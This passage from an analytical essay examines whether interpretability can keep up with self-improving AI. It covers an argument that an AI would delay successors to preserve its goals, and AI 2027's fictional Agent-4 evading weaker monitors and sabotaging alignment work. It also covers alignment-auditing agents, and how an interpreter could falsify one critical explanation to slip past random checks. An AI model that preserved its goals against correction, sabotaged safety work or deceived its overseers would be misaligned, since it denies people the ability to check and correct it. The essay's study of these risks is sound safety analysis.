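| New tools or control code | Fairly low | They still hold, but there is new code to read |
| Short-lived copies | Fairly low if the copies don't compete | They still hold for each copy |
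| Further training | High | People have to check them again |
| A new architecture or successor | High | People have to start again |

The changes that are safest for the system also do the least damage to existing explanations of it. On Salib's argument, the system would delay riskier changes until it could interpret its own goals well enough to pass them on. It would therefore have its own reason to invest in interpretability, regardless of how much people were willing to spend on it. This delay would prevent much of the rapid change that Cannell feared, at least for a while. An AI that could interpret its own goals that well would also have knowledge that people very much want. According to the forum post, such a system could end the delay by turning itself into code, because it could then edit its thinking directly without risking its goals in a new round of training.

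But the argument covers only systems that plan ahead and can influence the decision. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its edits by test scores, and nothing in that procedure protects the earlier version's goals. People also still decide which models to build. Claude already "leads" some of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision, which doesn't look like a system holding back its successors. This doesn't cleanly test Salib's prediction, though, because he acknowledges that people could push AI beyond human ability themselves.

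In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 faces Salib's problem. It initially understands how AI goals work no better than people do, and its own drives conflict. It avoids resolving the conflict by building Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. *AI 2027 Response* discusses whether Agent-4 would have trouble trusting Agent-5. If Salib is right, the scenario requires Agent-4 to solve a very hard problem in about two months.

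### Paying for interpretation with AI labour

Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If a model has a billion features, as Amodei suggested, each of those people would have to explain almost 7 million. At one feature a minute, that would take more than 50 years of full-time work, and they would still need to connect the features into circuits.

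OpenAI introduced the basic method for explaining neurons automatically in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 writes a short explanation of a neuron, such as "words to do with sailing", and a second copy uses that explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each word of new text. The score is roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation doesn't help. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar test on their sparse model.

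OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the part of GPT-2 that it studied. Just over 1,000 explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short explanation of them could have scored well. Even a high-scoring explanation predicts only when a neuron is active, not what it does.

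Amodei says Anthropic uses AI in this way to identify and label features. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a hidden fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. AI agents can now carry out longer investigations like this too. Anthropic later gave a similar task to an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its features. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent found the underlying fault in 13 percent of attempts, and the rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

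These results are useful because the researchers knew the right answer. They also suggest that making many attempts can partly compensate for unreliable agents, which matters if AI labour becomes plentiful. *AI 2027* assumes something similar. Interpretability needs a lot of thinking and relatively little computing for experiments, so cheap AI researchers would speed it up more than they would speed up work that depends on huge training runs. In the earlier example of cost and budget, the budget could then grow about as fast as the supply of AI researchers, though the systems they had to explain would also grow more complex.

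Automation could also change what counts as interpretability. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that developers will probably automate interpretability research by training AI systems against robust measures of success. A method would count as successful if it used a model's internals and did better than observing behaviour alone. For example, developers could train a detector on models whose lies they already knew about and reward it for catching those lies. The detector might work very well without explaining anything. That would help with safety, but people would then have a second opaque system monitoring the first.

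### Whether to trust the interpreter

In the discussion under *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, Cannell said people could keep up provided they handed the work to systems they already trusted. He compared this to iterated amplification, a proposal in which people use many copies of a trusted AI to help them train and judge a slightly stronger one, then use copies of that one to judge the next. But people would still need a way to establish trust in the first system. If they interpret it by hand, it can't be much more complex than what they can already understand, and if another AI interprets it, they have to trust that AI instead.

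A long chain also accumulates risk. If each system in the chain has a 95 percent chance of judging the next one correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of ten judgements are correct is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Using several interpreters at each step would help if they made different mistakes. Three interpreters that each miss 10 percent of faults would together miss only 0.1 percent if their mistakes were independent, but still 10 percent if they all missed the same faults. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* argues that automated research on AI safety will tend to have this problem. Human scientists correct one another because they work separately and make different errors, whereas related models tend to make the same ones. These errors would also be scattered throughout the research, so nobody could separate the unreliable parts and check only those.

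*AI 2027* shows how such a chain might fail. In its fictional scenario, the company OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, but Agent-4's internal language is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. When Agent-5 arrives, the older monitors are obsolete and Agent-4 is helping its successor. Yet a weaker system does find some evidence against Agent-4. Simple probes detect that Agent-4 is thinking about deception, and its work on some alignment tasks improves when noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests it had been sabotaging them. However, OpenBrain can't rule out that the probes are wrong.

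People can test some of an interpreter's explanations, rather than trust it completely, by editing the network and seeing whether the explanations' predictions hold. Testing a random sample is a good way to measure honest error but a very poor way to catch deliberate deception. Suppose an interpreter explains a million features and 2 percent of the explanations are wrong. If people check 150 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the interpreter has falsified only the one explanation that matters, their chance of finding it is 0.015 percent.

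Faults that people plant are a better test of an interpreter's honesty, provided it can't distinguish them from real ones. Agent-4 recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its ordinary work. Developers could also use an interpreter that has little to gain from misleading them, such as a narrow tool or an older model that didn't help design the new system. The forum post recommends something similar. This approach works best when the trusted interpreter is almost as capable as the system it interprets, so it would work less well for a system that improved quickly.

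### What developers are willing to spend

Cannell assumed that people's willingness to pay for interpretability would not change enormously. Amodei's 2025 essay described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

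Dario Amodei said Anthropic was increasing its work on interpretability and aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That deadline is now close, and researchers still describe their best explanations as incomplete. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and suggested that if the United States had a lead of one or two years in AI, it could use part of that time to improve interpretability. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks for a pause to build a more transparent and less capable system, but the company refuses because a competitor is two months behind.

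Developers would have a stronger reason to pay for interpretability if understanding a model helped them improve it. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares training to an astronomically expensive lottery ticket, because developers can't tell in advance how their data and objectives will affect the model. If interpretability could prevent even a few failed training runs, it might pay for itself. Goodfire has an interest in saying so, however. The researcher who worked on weight-sparse transformers doubted that full understanding would make training much cheaper.

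A commercial motive would increase spending on interpretability, but the resulting explanations might not be ones people can understand. A company trying to improve a model needs explanations that its engineers, or the AI systems doing its research, can use to raise performance. If AI systems do most of the research, those explanations don't have to be readable by people. Translating them and checking the translations would need separate funding, and competition gives companies less reason to protect that funding than any other part of the budget.
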